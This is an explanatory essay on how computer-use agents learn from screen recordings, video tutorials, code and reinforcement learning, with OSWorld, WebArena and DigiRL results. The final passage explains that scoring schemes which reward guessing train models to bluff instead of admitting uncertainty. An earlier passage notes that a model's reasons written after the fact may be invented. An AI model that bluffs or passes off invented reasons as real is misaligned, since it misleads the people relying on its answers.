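A log of computer use records a person's clicks but not the reasons for them. Suppose a clerk books a meeting for Tuesday because a colleague has just told her on the phone that Monday is a holiday. The recording shows only a calendar and a click on Tuesday. A clone trained on it may learn to book meetings on Tuesdays, or it may pick a day at random and then act as if it had a good reason for the choice. Steinhardt and Evans noticed a related gap. A student's computer may record her reading course notes every evening, but not the exam she takes in a hall or the job she gets afterwards. An IRL algorithm could infer that she reads the notes because she enjoys it.

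Wang and colleagues added the reasons for each action afterwards. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and gave it the goal, the earlier steps, the person's action and the screen, with a red mark where the person had clicked. Claude wrote a long, detailed train of thought leading to that action. It also compared the screens before and after each step to find mistakes. The agent learned from Claude's comments on the mistaken steps, but didn't learn to copy the steps themselves.

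With these reasons and several other changes, an agent trained on a similar number of recordings completed 18.5% of the OSWorld tasks within 15 steps. In a narrower test on fewer recordings, adding the comments on mistakes to a simpler kind of written reasoning raised the score from 11.5% to 15.3%. The largest agent, with 72 billion parameters, also had more data, including 8,000 attempts by other AI systems. It reached 45.0% in 2025 on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% that year.

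Claude's reasons may differ from the person's, because Claude was shown the click before explaining it and had no information about the phone call. An invented reason is good enough for an agent that only has to book meetings, as long as it leads to the right action. It would be a poor basis for learning what the clerk values, because the inferred values would partly be Claude's guesses.

### Getting clicks and keystrokes from video

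Baker and colleagues, who labelled Minecraft videos in 2022, mentioned computer use as another field where public data lacks labels. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, used the same approach on YouTube tutorials for spreadsheets, operating systems and other software. They collected about 10,000 hours of video and kept 7,377 hours in which a cursor was visible most of the time. An inverse dynamics model then identified the actions. One part of the model, trained on 154 hours of recorded computer use, detected when each action took place and what kind it was. Another part worked out details such as the position of a click or the text typed. They obtained 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos.

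Lu and colleagues checked how many actions the model found in recordings where they knew the answer. They also judged by eye whether 500 of its descriptions of actions in YouTube videos were right:

| Action | Found in test recordings | Correct details in YouTube videos |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | 80% | 74% |
| Clicking | 76% | 71% |
| Typing text | 64% | 67% |
| Dragging | 52% | 37% |
| Pressing a single key | 8% | 36% |

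The model missed most single key presses because they leave little trace on the screen. Keyboard shortcuts have the same problem. When someone reopens a closed browser tab with Ctrl+Shift+T, the video shows only the tab appearing, whereas it would show every click if they used the history menu. A model trained to imitate such videos will therefore tend to learn slower methods.

Even so, the labels helped. An agent that had learned only from recorded demonstrations completed 9.3% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks in October 2025, and one that had first learned from the videos completed 15.8%, or 13.3% with half of the videos. Raising the limit from 20 steps to 50 increased the video-trained agent's score from 14.1% to 15.8% but did not change the other agent's. A 7-billion-parameter agent that Wang and colleagues trained from the same original model on their own careful recordings did better,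 scoring 28.1% with the same limit of 50 steps, though it also had much more training.

Tutorials have an advantage over silent logs because the presenter often explains what they are doing. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 write a reason for each step, and gave it a transcript of what the presenter said from a minute before the step to a minute after it. These reasons are probably closer to the presenter's own than any a model could infer from the screen alone.

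The company Standard Intelligence has worked on a far larger scale. According to its *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, contractors recorded 40,000 hours of labelled computer use, and an inverse dynamics model trained on these recordings then labelled 11 million hours of video. The company trained its agent, FDM-1, on part of this labelled video. FDM-1 watches continuous video at 30 frames per second instead of separate screenshots, and it doesn't write out its reasons before it acts.

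Some actions become clear only much later. Copying text, for example, changes nothing on the screen, so the company's labelling model identifies it when the text appears elsewhere, perhaps minutes afterwards. By contrast, p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, which anyone can download, uses ten screenshots covering about two seconds, so it can identify only actions that those frames imply.

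In Standard Intelligence's own tests, FDM-1 learned to use the mouse better from the recovered labels than from the contractors' true ones. It learned typing more slowly from the recovered labels, which the company attributes to errors in them. Lu and colleagues' results also show a weakness with keys. Standard Intelligence gives no score on a public benchmark, so nobody can compare FDM-1 with the other agents or tell whether an agent trained on enough video can do without written reasons.

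### Clicking compared with writing code

Suppose someone wants to rename 300 photographs. A person might select each file, type a new name and press Enter, which takes 900 actions. An agent can do the same, but if each action works 99.9% of the time, it will finish without an error in only 41% of attempts. It could instead write a few lines of code that rename all the files at once. A mistake in the code could spoil all 300 names, but the agent can test the code on one file first.

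People click because they have one hand on a mouse, type slowly and usually can't program. An agent that copies them works within human limits that don't apply to it. Steinhardt and Evans worried about human actions that a software agent could never perform. In computer use, the agent can perform all the human actions, but it also has better actions available.

*Beyond Browsing* (2024), by Yueqi Song and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, compared three agents on WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of an online shop, a forum and other websites. An agent that browsed the pages completed about 15% of the tasks. One that sent commands to the websites' programming interfaces completed 29%, and one that could do either completed 39%.

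*CoAct-1* (August 2025), by Linxin Song and colleagues, describes a desktop system in which one part writes programs, another clicks, and a third divides the work between them. They report that it completed 60.8% of the OSWorld tasks and needed about 10 steps on average, compared with about 15 for leading agents that only click. The step counts somewhat overstate the advantage of writing programs, because a single script counts as one step however much it does. The systems also used different language models, so not all of the difference comes from the code.

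Both results are more than a year old, and agents have become much better since. The agent that could both browse and use programming interfaces did best, so neither result is a reason to give up clicking altogether. Some programs have no programming interface, or one that leaves out half of the functions, and an agent has to use the missing functions the way a human does.

Language models also learned to write code by imitation, from programs that people wrote and published. An agent that renames a folder of photographs with a script is doing what a programmer would do. Screen recordings show how ordinary users work, and for this task the agent does better by imitating programmers instead.

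### What reinforcement learning adds

Even an agent that has learned the better method may not use it reliably. When Wang and colleagues asked one of their agents to reopen a closed tab, it sometimes used the shortcut and sometimes the history menu, which takes many more steps and fails more often. Suppose it chooses each method half the time, and the shortcut works in 95% of attempts and the menu in 60%. It then succeeds 77.5% of the time. Imitation doesn't correct this if the demonstrators used both methods. Reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that worked, so the agent learns to choose the shortcut more often, and its success rate can rise towards 95%.

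Agents can often improve a lot this way. In 2025, the same agent completed 18.4% of the OSWorld tasks on a single attempt, but succeeded at least once in 16 attempts on 39.2%. It could already complete the additional tasks occasionally, and needed to learn which of its attempts to repeat.

Hao Bai, Yifei Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of reinforcement learning on Android phone tasks in *DigiRL* (2024). A model trained only to imitate human recordings completed 17.7% of the tasks. After it practised on phones, with another AI model judging whether each attempt had succeeded, it completed 67.2%. Reinforcement learning helped WebGPT (2021) less. Human judges preferred answers from the version trained with it to the pure imitator's answers 58% of the time. Having the imitator write 64 answers and picking the one that a model of human preferences scored highest did better, at 68%.

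Practice of this kind needs a reward, which is easy to write for many computer tasks. For example, a script can check whether the 300 files have the right names. The script can also be too strict, or strict in a way the user wouldn't mind. Wang and colleagues mention agents that failed only because they didn't click "Save".

Reinforcement learning can also handle the problem of the librarian's bridges, because it gives the model feedback on which of its own answers are wrong. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, which is worse than "I don't know". But Becker and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Adam Kalai and colleagues that common methods of training and testing reward guessing and penalise admissions of uncertainty. If a right answer earns 1 point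 and everything else earns nothing, the same guess scores 0.1 points on average, and reinforcement learning trains the model to bluff, as imitation did.
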